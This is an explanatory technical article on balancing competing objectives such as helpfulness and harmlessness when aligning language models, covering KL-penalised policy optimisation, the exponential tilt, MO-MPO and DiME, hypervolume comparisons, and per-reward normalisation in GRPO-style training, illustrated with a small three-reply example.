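# Balancing competing language-model objectives by distributional policy optimisation and controlled decoding

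## What does it mean to balance several objectives in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response, so the model also assigns a probability to every whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over actions is called a policy. Here the action is the response, and the policy is written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Developers first train a model to imitate large amounts of text and then align it, which means adjusting it so that its responses meet further criteria. The model before alignment is the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

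The objectives often conflict. A developer may want answers that are helpful, harmless and short. If a user asks about the dose of a medicine, a refusal is short and harmless but doesn't help. A thorough answer helps, but it takes several paragraphs and carries some risk if the user intends to misuse the information. Balancing the objectives means deciding how much of one to give up for another, then obtaining a policy that makes that trade-off. One family of methods, distributional policy optimisation, retrains the model and limits how far each objective can move it. Another, controlled decoding, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and reweights or selects its output during generation. The two families share most of their mathematics.

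### Reward and drift

Optimising for a criterion requires a numerical score, and for most criteria that score comes from a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how reward models are usually trained. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a function $r$ under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a learned reward has no natural zero. Other rewards need no learning. For example, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) rewards longer responses with $\log(T/1024)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. It also uses a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, learned from human comparisons,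 so the annotators decide how to trade one off against the other.

Three standard methods recur below. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with a classification loss, so it needs no separate reward model. Best-of-K leaves the model unchanged, samples K full responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

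*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if a language model is trained only to maximise reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie. Neither more exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Real reward models are also far from perfect. Korbak and colleagues cite figures showing that the annotators behind two well-known ones agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, which is a further reason to keep the policy close to the original model.

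The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the base model is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. It is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that the base model could never produce. "Drift" below means this divergence.

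### The exponential tilt

There are two ways to write down the compromise between reward and drift. The first charges a price for drift. For a reward $R$ and a positive number $\eta$, the penalised problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its solution takes a few lines, here following the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues. Dividing by $-\eta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

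$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\eta)}\right]$$

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\eta)$ be its sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\eta}}{Z(x)}$$

The expression to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies each base probability by $\exp(R/\eta)$ and renormalises: an exponential tilt of the base model. The number $\eta$ is the temperature. A small value lets the reward move the policy a long way, and a large one leaves it near the base model. (Notation varies. Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\eta$, while Mudgal and colleagues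 put a factor $\lambda=1/\eta$ on the reward instead.)

The second formulation sets a budget. The constrained problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\epsilon$. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), the single-objective algorithm on which the distributional method builds, solves it with a Lagrangian, which adds the unused part of the budget to the objective at a price $\eta$:

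$$L(\pi,\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]+\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the term $\eta\epsilon$ is constant and the rest is the penalised problem, so the maximiser is the same tilt. Substituting it back gives a function of $\eta$ alone, the dual, $g(\eta)=\eta\epsilon+\eta\log Z$, and the right temperature minimises this function. (The printed derivation in that paper has sign errors in the normalising constant. *SPO* (2024), a later paper on policy optimisation by sequential Monte Carlo, has the correct signs and derives the same dual.) The dual is convex, and its slope is $\epsilon$ minus the drift of the tilted policy, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) shows for a more general case. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the policy's drift equals its budget $\epsilon$.

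So we choose the temperature in the first problem, whereas solving the second determines it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020), a robotics paper that uses the same constraint, notes that $\epsilon=0$ returns the starting policy, while a very large $\epsilon$ effectively removes the constraint and returns the greedy policy, which always takes the best action. If the budget applies to the average drift across many prompts, they all share one temperature, and prompts whose responses differ more in reward use more of the budget. The robotics paper instead constrains each state separately, so each state has its own temperature.

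For a single reward on a fixed scale, choosing between a fixed KL penalty weight $\eta$ and a fixed KL limit $\epsilon$ is a matter of convenience, but the choice matters when the scale can change. Multiplying every reward by 20 moves the policy much further if $\eta$ is fixed. If $\epsilon$ is fixed, the solution for $\eta$ also grows by a factor of 20 and the policy stays where it was. *SPO* gives this lower sensitivity to reward scale as its reason for fixing $\epsilon$. Scale matters even more with several rewards in different units, which is why the distributional method gives each objective its own KL limit.

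Korbak and colleagues read the tilt as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $\exp(R/\eta)$ is the likelihood of some favourable evidence (say, that the response is inoffensive), and the tilted policy is the posterior. The likelihood is a probability only if the reward is never positive. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this condition because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This reading separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates the target by searching for the parameters whose distribution lies closest to it, while decoding methods draw samples that imitate it. Some approximation is unavoidable because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Decoding methods can use value functions instead, which predict a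 response's final reward from its unfinished beginning.

It is less certain how well this picture describes real training runs. Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little help in choosing hyperparameters and does not yet explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift in earlier experiments. For small drifts the tilt does produce such a law, with a gain of about $\sigma_R\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, but this does not account for a whole training run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a more practical doubt, arguing that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the drift reaches a threshold. In the experiments it cites, the penalty increased the measured reward at a given drift but not the true reward.

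### Three replies, two rewards

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of adding a second reward. A prompt has three possible replies, equally likely under the base model. The first reward stands for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. A frank answer earns (4, 1), a careful answer (3, 3) and a refusal (1, 4). The example is close in form to a three-action test problem in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020).

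The most common way to handle two rewards is linear scalarisation, which assigns weights $w_k$, forms the weighted sum $R=\sum_k w_k R_k$, and treats $R$ as the only reward. With weights of one half each, the three replies score 2.5, 3 and 2.5. At $\eta=1$ the tilt gives the following.

| Reward in the tilt | Frank (4, 1) | Careful (3, 3) | Refusal (1, 4) | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness | KL (nats) |
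|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Helpfulness alone | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 3.64 | 1.62 | 0.385 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 0.030 |

Optimising for helpfulness alone makes the frank answer dominant and lowers harmlessness by about one point. The equal weighting favours the careful answer only slightly, because averaging two opposed rewards gives nearly equal scores. The two policies drift by very different amounts at the same temperature. If the weighted sum is given the same drift budget as the helpfulness policy, 0.385 nats, its temperature falls to about 0.27, and the careful answer then has probability 0.762 and the other two 0.119 each. Two policies with the same $\eta$ are therefore not necessarily comparable, and researchers comparing methods have to report the drift at which their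 comparison holds.

The weights apply to rewards in whatever units those rewards have, so weighting two objectives at one half each expresses an equal preference only if their rewards have similar scales. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' main objection to scalarisation is that someone who knows which objective matters more must still know the scale of every reward before choosing a weight.

### Comparing whole sets of policies

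Judging how well a method trades off objectives requires more than one policy, so one varies the weights or budgets to obtain many policies and looks at those with the best trade-offs. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy improves its expected reward on one objective without lowering it on another. In the example, ignoring drift, every policy that always gives the same reply is on the front, and so is any mixture of the frank and careful answers, or of the careful answer and the refusal. An even mixture of frank answers and refusals is not on the front, because its average reward is (2.5, 2.5) and the careful answer has a higher reward on both objectives.

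If the careful answer's rewards were (2, 2) instead, the even mixture would have higher rewards on average, and no choice of weights would make the careful answer the top-scoring reply. Some users might still prefer a consistently middling answer to an even chance of a reckless one or a refusal. Expected rewards cannot reflect that preference, so a front drawn from them omits it.

Researchers commonly summarise a front with a single number, its hypervolume. This is the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy on the front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point that is worse than all the policies. With two objectives, it is an area. A larger hypervolume is better, and can come from better policies or a wider spread of them.

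The choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose method A finds only the two extreme policies, (4, 1) and (1, 4), and method B finds only (3, 3). Measured from (0, 0), A covers an area of 7 and B covers 9. Measured from (−2, −2), A covers 27 and B covers 25. *Dominance Move* (2017), a paper on comparing sets of solutions, gives a similar example in which scores of 44 and 40 become 48 and 49. These reversals happen because a distant reference point favours extreme solutions, while a near one favours those in the middle, as *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends choosing a distant point for people who care most about the extremes.

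A common convention puts the reference point slightly beyond the worst value found on each objective. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) puts it a tenth of the range beyond. For the three replies, this gives (0.7, 0.7). Leaving mixtures aside, the three policies that each always give one reply together cover 5.89 from that point, and the careful answer alone covers 5.29. A method that found only the careful answer would therefore score only about a tenth less than one that found all three. The convention is reasonable, but the choice of reference point affects the scores.

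The choice of units affects hypervolume comparisons less than it affects weights. Rescaling an objective multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor and preserves the ranking, according to *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023), provided that the reference point is rescaled with the objective. Abdolmaleki and colleagues do this for a simulated humanoid that must run while saving energy. They set the reference point at a task reward of zero and an energy penalty of −10,000, using −100,000 instead when they make the penalty ten times as large. The hypervolumes of their two methods can be compared within each setting but not between settings.

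## How does distributional multi-objective policy optimisation work?

When rewards are in different units, the weights on them do not show how much each objective matters. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for every square foot it cleans and penalised for the kilowatt-hours it uses and the newtons of force its motors exert. An engineer would have to find suitable weights by trial and error.

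Multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO) uses KL budgets instead of weights. For each objective $k$, the designer chooses a number $\epsilon_k$, in nats, that limits how far the policy may move when it is improved for that objective alone. MO-MPO improves the policy once for each objective and then merges the resulting probability distributions, whereas scalarisation adds the rewards together and improves the policy once.

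### One update, step by step

MO-MPO trains a policy that takes a sequence of actions. In a state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. For a robot, the state consists of joint angles and sensor readings. For a language model, it would be the prompt and the text so far. Training consists of many small updates, each starting from the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The budgets limit each update but not the total drift from the policy at the start of training, which can keep growing.

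Each update begins by evaluating the current policy. MO-MPO trains a separate Q-function for each objective, where $Q_k(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward on objective $k$ if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning would make each prediction too high, because it assumes that the best action for that objective will always follow, while the policy has to serve the other objectives too. Abdolmaleki and colleagues take this point from Russell and Zimdars, who called the error the "illusion of control". If the whole response is one action, as with the three replies above, $Q_k$ is the reward $R_k$.

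Next, the algorithm finds an improved distribution $q_k$ for each objective, ignoring the others:

$$\max_{q_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q_k}[Q_k(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\bigr]\le\epsilon_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits. This is the constrained problem of the previous section with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in place of the base model, so the solution is again an exponential tilt:

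$$q_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

Each objective has its own temperature, which comes from its own convex dual:

$$\eta_k=\arg\min_{\eta>0}\;\;\eta\,\epsilon_k+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

The algorithm estimates these expectations from samples. By default it draws 512 states from a store of past experience and 20 actions for each state from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It updates $\eta_k$ by taking a few gradient steps on the dual from the previous value, rather than solving the dual from scratch each time, and keeps the result positive. The distribution $q_k$ is a list of weights on the sampled actions. Using a separate neural network for each objective instead would take more computation and satisfy the budget only approximately. Abdolmaleki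 and colleagues point out that the budgets would then no longer be a reliable way to state a preference.

The last part of the update fits one policy, with parameters $\theta$, to all the distributions:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\sum_a q_k(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\bigr]\le\beta$$

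This is weighted maximum likelihood, the loss used in ordinary supervised learning. Each sampled action is a training example, weighted by the sum of its weights under all the $q_k$. The limit $\beta$ defines a trust region that stops the policy from overfitting to a few samples. If the policy can represent any distribution and $\beta$ is large, the best fit is the average (a mixture) of the $q_k$. A smaller $\beta$ blends some of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ into that average. For the robotics policies, which are Gaussian, the algorithm limits changes to the mean and the covariance separately, with a much tighter limit on the covariance so that the policy does not stop exploring too early.

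MO-V-MPO is a variant for on-policy training, where the algorithm learns only from actions that the current policy has just taken. This provides one action per state, so the algorithm can't compare actions within a state. MO-V-MPO learns to predict the value of each state and estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than predicted. It applies the same tilt to state-action pairs and uses only the top half of the advantages in each batch.

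### Why the scale of a reward drops out

With a fixed budget, as noted above, the temperature grows in proportion to the reward. To see why, multiply every value of $Q_k$ by a positive number $c$. Writing $g$ for the original dual and $g_c$ for the new one, and substituting $c\eta$ for $\eta$, gives

$$g_c(c\eta)=c\eta\,\epsilon_k+c\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,Q_k(s,a)}{c\,\eta}\right)\right]=c\,g(\eta)$$

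The two functions have the same shape, so if $\eta_k$ minimises the first, $c\,\eta_k$ minimises the second. The tilt depends only on the ratio $Q_k/\eta_k$, and $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$ are both scaled by $c$, so $q_k$ and the policy fitted to it don't change.

The three replies, with rewards of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), illustrate this. A budget of about 0.385 nats for each objective sets both temperatures to 1. Multiplying the helpfulness rewards by 20 raises them to 80, 60 and 20. Each cell below lists the probabilities of the frank answer, the careful answer and the refusal, in that order.

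| Distribution | Original rewards | Helpfulness × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, budget 0.385 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 ($\eta=1$) | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 ($\eta=20$) |
| Harmlessness, budget 0.385 | 0.035, 0.259, 0.705 ($\eta=1$) | 0.035, 0.259, 0.705 ($\eta=1$) |
| Equally weighted sum, fixed $\eta=1$ | 0.274, 0.452, 0.274 | 0.9999, 0.0001, 0.0000 |
| Equally weighted sum, budget 0.385 | 0.119, 0.762, 0.119 ($\eta\approx0.27$) | 0.701, 0.266, 0.033 ($\eta\approx9.3$) |

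The bottom row is the fairest comparison with scalarisation, because the baseline in the experiments below also has a KL budget. The budget keeps the weighted sum from collapsing onto one reply in a single update, but harmlessness still barely affects the distribution, which is almost the same as for helpfulness alone.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran scalarisation and MO-MPO to convergence on a problem of this kind, with three actions and a uniform starting policy. When the rewards were of similar size, both methods chose the compromise action under equal preferences, and each objective's best action when the settings favoured that objective. When they multiplied the first reward by 20, scalarisation chose the first objective's best action under equal weights and even with a weight of 0.9 on the second objective. MO-MPO's choices stayed the same.

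### What a budget expresses

Someone still has to choose each objective's budget. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest values between 0.001 and 0.1, equal for objectives that matter equally and lower for a penalty than for the main task, since a robot trained with too much weight on penalties learns to stand still. Only the ratios between budgets should affect the final policy, but their overall size affects training. Very small budgets make it slow, and large ones can make it unstable because the Q-functions are unreliable early on and push the policy in the wrong direction.

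A short calculation shows what the ratios mean. When $\epsilon_k$ is small, the exponential in the tilt is nearly linear. In a single state, write $\bar Q_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the mean and standard deviation of $Q_k$ under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The temperature is then about $\sigma_k/\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$, and averaging the distributions of $N$ objectives gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\approx\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\left[1+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{Q_k(a)-\bar Q_k}{\sigma_k}\right]$$

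Scalarisation would take the same step with weights proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_k}/\sigma_k$. So with small budgets, MO-MPO behaves like a weighted sum of the objectives, each first divided by its current spread. Doubling an objective's influence therefore requires four times the budget. In the three-action test, budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 amount to weights in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, a much milder preference than the 9 to 1 used for scalarisation.

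The conference version of the paper explains MO-MPO's advantage similarly. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that the spread of each reward depends on the current policy, so as the policy improves, fixed weights come to represent a different preference from the one the engineer started with. MO-MPO's temperatures adapt at every update, so each objective keeps the influence that its budget allows. If the temperatures were fixed, they say, MO-MPO would have the same problem as fixed weights. They discuss normalising rewards during training as related work, but their experiments compare MO-MPO only with fixed weights and don't test how well a weighted sum would do with rescaled rewards.

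With large budgets the approximation fails, and the result can be worse than the starting point. At 0.385 nats, the average of the two distributions in the table gives the frank answer and the refusal a probability of 0.370 each and the careful answer only 0.259, because each distribution favours its own extreme over the reply that is second best for both. Expected reward falls from 2.67 to 2.63 on both objectives. With budgets of 0.01 nats, the careful answer's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.343, and both rewards improve a little. In this example the gain becomes a loss at about 0.137 nats. The recommended range lies below that, although the stated reason for it is that the Q-functions are unreliable.

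### Experiments in toy worlds and robotics

None of the experiments involved language. The simplest full task was Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine moves around an 11 × 10 grid containing ten treasures. More valuable treasures lie further away, and every step carries a penalty of 1, so each treasure is one point on the Pareto front. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained scalarised policies with 101 different weightings. Together, these policies found eight of the ten points, while MO-MPO found all ten.

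This result is weak evidence about the quality of the methods, because MO-MPO had 303 settings, three times as many as scalarisation. According to a footnote in the paper, scalarisation almost always found the best policy for the weights it received, so better-chosen weights should find all ten points as well. The more informative result is that similar ratios between the two budgets led to similar treasures whether the time budget was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, as assumed in the paper's advice on choosing budgets.

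The larger tests used simulated robots. In one, the humanoid had to run while saving energy. Three others used a five-fingered hand. In "touch" and "turn", the hand had to press a block or turn a dial without hitting it hard, an objective called minimising pain. In "orient", it had to touch a peg, lift it and turn it upright, three objectives that support each other. The baseline, scalarised MPO, also had a separate Q-function for each objective and differed from MO-MPO only in taking a weighted sum of them before a single tilt. The table gives the hypervolume of the front that each method found, and the last column is MO-MPO's hypervolume divided by the baseline's.

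| Task | Scalarised | MO-MPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid run, midway through training | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁶ | 3.0 |
| Humanoid run, end of training | 6.4 × 10⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁶ | 1.11 |
| Humanoid run, scale test, normal penalty | 5.0 × 10⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁶ | 1.18 |
| Humanoid run, scale test, penalty × 10 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁷ | 2.65 |
| Hand, touch, midway through training | 14.3 | 15.6 | 1.09 |
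| Hand, touch | 16.2 | 16.4 | 1.01 |
| Hand, turn | 14.4 | 15.4 | 1.07 |
| Hand, orient | 2.8 × 10⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁴ | 1.00 |
| Motion capture (on-policy versions) | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.88 |

MO-MPO's clearest gain over scalarisation is in the scale test. The reference point moved with the tenfold penalty, so a method unaffected by scale should score ten times as much as before. Scalarisation reached only about half its expected score, and its policies no longer ran well. MO-MPO scored 69 million, above the expected 59 million.

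That excess also gives a rough idea of the noise. In theory, the two MO-MPO results should agree after correcting for the change of scale, but they differ by 17%. This could be due to chance differences between runs, or to temperatures that adapt slowly after starting from the same value. The advantages of 11% and 18% at the normal scale are about as large as this discrepancy. The 11% comes from a single training run for each of 100 settings per method. On "touch" and "turn", MO-MPO had 15 settings and scalarisation had 10, and extra policies can only increase a hypervolume. The theory predicts the tie on "orient", because the three rewards have similar scales and do not conflict.

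Part of the benefit may come from the separate Q-functions, which MO-MPO shares with the baseline. Ordinary MPO, trained with one Q-function for the weighted reward, reached a hypervolume of 2.2 million on the humanoid task. The paper compares this with the figures for the tenfold penalty, where scalarised MPO's hypervolume is more than ten times as large. If the ordinary MPO runs used the normal penalty, they should instead be compared with scalarised MPO's 6.4 million, which is about three times as large. Even that gap is much larger than the one between scalarised MPO and MO-MPO at the end of normal training.

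Scalarisation had the higher hypervolume on the motion-capture task, in which a simulated humanoid had to imitate about 40 minutes of recorded human movement, with five rewards for different aspects of the match. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained only a handful of policies with each method because training took so much computation. In response to the result, they compare the policies individually. No scalarised policy dominated any MO-V-MPO policy, and the only scalarised policies that MO-V-MPO's did not dominate had very high or very low rewards for matching joint velocities. They consider such policies undesirable and report that MO-V-MPO's humanoids jittered less at the feet. The argument is reasonable for imitation, where every aspect of the movement matters. But hypervolume also favours a wide spread of policies in the other tasks, including those where MO-MPO scored higher.

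The only test on real hardware used a Sawyer robot arm, which had to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces on its wrist low. The two scalarised policies, with weights of 0.95 and 0.8 on the task, each began by learning one objective and neglecting the other. MO-MPO, with budgets of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for the force, improved on both objectives throughout training. It matched the 0.95 policy on task reward and the 0.8 policy on force. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

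The limitation that Abdolmaleki and colleagues stress is the number of training runs MO-MPO needs. Each run produces one policy for one set of budgets, so tracing a Pareto front takes a separate run for every set tried. The humanoid experiment, with two objectives, took 100 runs. A grid with ten values for each ratio between budgets would need 10 runs for two objectives, 100 for three and 1,000 for four. Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose choosing the budgets more cleverly, or training one policy that takes the budgets as an input.

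### Moving the preference into the fitting step

A follow-up paper, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), keeps the per-objective distributions but criticises the way MO-MPO encodes preferences. Its own algorithm is called Distillation of a Mixture of Experts (DiME), the experts being the distributions $q_k$. Preferences are again weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one, but the weights now apply to distributions:

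$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi)\bigr]$$

In MO-MPO, a budget sets both how much an objective matters and how far that objective's distribution moves in one update. These two roles can conflict. If the budget for harmlessness is zero, its distribution is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the fitted policy is the average of the helpfulness distribution and the old policy. Harmlessness then has no influence on the direction of the update but still halves the step. In DiME, a weight of zero removes the objective altogether, and the budgets can all stay at whatever size makes training stable. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two distributions in the three-reply table, the fitted policy gives the frank answer 0.504, the careful answer 0.259 and the refusal 0.236. Multiplying helpfulness by 20 would again change nothing, as long as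 each distribution comes from a fixed budget.

The algorithm uses the preference only when fitting the policy, so any method of policy improvement can supply the distributions. This suits objectives that are not rewards in the usual sense. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* treats staying close to a teacher or to existing data as another objective that may conflict with the task. A teacher is already a probability distribution over actions, so it can serve as one of the experts without any tilt.

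The policy can also take the weights as an input. The algorithm varies them during training, and afterwards a user can request any trade-off from the same network. This avoids a separate training run for each point on the front, but one network then has to represent all the policies. The policy could also take MO-MPO's budgets as an input, but each combination of budgets would need its own temperatures.

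DiME improves flexibility more than it improves the trade-offs themselves. In tests that included a tenfold change in the scale of a reward, it found a front similar to MO-MPO's. The paper also tests DiME on a problem with a concave front, where no choice of weights on the rewards leads to a compromise. The careful answer was in this situation when its rewards were (2, 2). A Gaussian policy fitted to two experts with different most probable actions tends to settle between those actions, which can produce a compromise that a weighted sum of rewards would miss. A policy over a few separate replies has no intermediate reply to settle on, so it would divide its probability among the experts' most probable replies.

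The paper also relates DiME to scalarisation, by showing that both optimise the same objective and differ only in how they approximate it. The argument uses the Bayesian reading of the tilt, with improvement on objective $k$ as the favourable evidence. For a single state, the shared objective is a weighted sum of log likelihoods:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_k\alpha_k\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(a)}{\eta_k}\right)\right]$$

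This is awkward to maximise directly, so one works with a lower bound. For any distributions $q_k$,

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_k\alpha_k\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q_k}\!\left[\frac{Q_k(a)}{\eta_k}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi)\right)$$

The $q_k$ are called variational distributions, meaning that we may choose them freely to make the bound as high as possible. If every objective has its own, the best choice at $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the tilt for that objective, and the bound is exact there. Holding the $q_k$ fixed and maximising over $\pi$ then gives DiME's weighted fit. If all the objectives have to share one distribution $q$, the terms combine, and the best choice is

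$$q(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\eta_k}Q_k(a)\right)$$

which is linear scalarisation with weights $\alpha_k/\eta_k$. A shared distribution is a restriction, so its bound can never be higher. For the three replies, with equal weights and both temperatures at 1, separate distributions reach the true value of $J$ under the base model, 3.25, while the shared one reaches 2.70.

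A tighter bound helps only if we want to maximise $J$, which is not the same as expected reward. At a temperature of 1, always giving the careful answer scores 3.00 on $J$, while an even split between frank answers and refusals scores 3.36, even though the careful answer has a higher expected reward on both objectives. The exponential favours replies that score very highly on one objective, as it did in the MO-MPO update with large budgets. Above a temperature of about 2.08, which corresponds to the same 0.137 nats, the careful answer scores higher than the even split.

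## How is a language model fine-tuned for several objectives?

Abdolmaleki and colleagues developed MO-MPO for control tasks, but little in the algorithm is specific to robots. It needs sampled actions, a score for each action on every objective, and a policy that can learn by weighted likelihood. A language model with several reward models provides all three. Methods tested on language models use many of the same parts, though most express the preference as weights or thresholds instead of KL budgets.

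### Applying MO-MPO to text

The simplest way to apply MO-MPO to text is to treat a whole response as one action. For each prompt in a batch, the current model writes $K$ responses, and every reward model scores all of them. The reward arrives only at the end of a response, so the algorithm needs no Q-functions. It solves one dual per objective over the batch to find the temperature $\eta_k$, and gives response $y_i$ the weight

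$$q_k(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(R_k(x,y_i)/\eta_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(R_k(x,y_j)/\eta_k)}$$

The model then trains on its own responses, weighting each one by the sum of its $q_k$ or, in DiME, by $\sum_k\alpha_k q_k$.

MO-MPO does not limit how far the policy drifts in total. This is a bigger problem for a language model than for a robot that learns from scratch, because the language model gets its fluency from the base model and can lose that fluency. DiME could include the base model as a teacher, with its own weight among the experts.

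Weighted likelihood is also noisy when $K$ is small, because it raises the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. Subtracting the average weight, $1/K$, leaves the expected first step unchanged and gives poor responses a negative weight. With a small budget $\epsilon_k$ this becomes

$$q_k(y_i\mid x)-\frac1K\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}}{K}\cdot\frac{R_k(x,y_i)-\bar R_k(x)}{\sigma_k}$$

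where $\bar R_k(x)$ is the mean reward of the $K$ responses to that prompt and $\sigma_k$ is the typical spread of the rewards within a prompt, taken over the whole batch.

### Normalising each reward separately

Language-model training already uses a very similar quantity. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO's update then uses the result to decide which responses to make more likely. With several rewards, a developer can add them up before this step or standardise each one first. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, standardises first. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give the combined score of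 response $i$ as

$$U_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\bar R_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

GDPO then standardises a second time, over the whole batch, which sets the overall size of the step. Apart from this scaling, GDPO with weights $w_k$ takes nearly the same step as MO-MPO with small budgets proportional to $w_k^2$.

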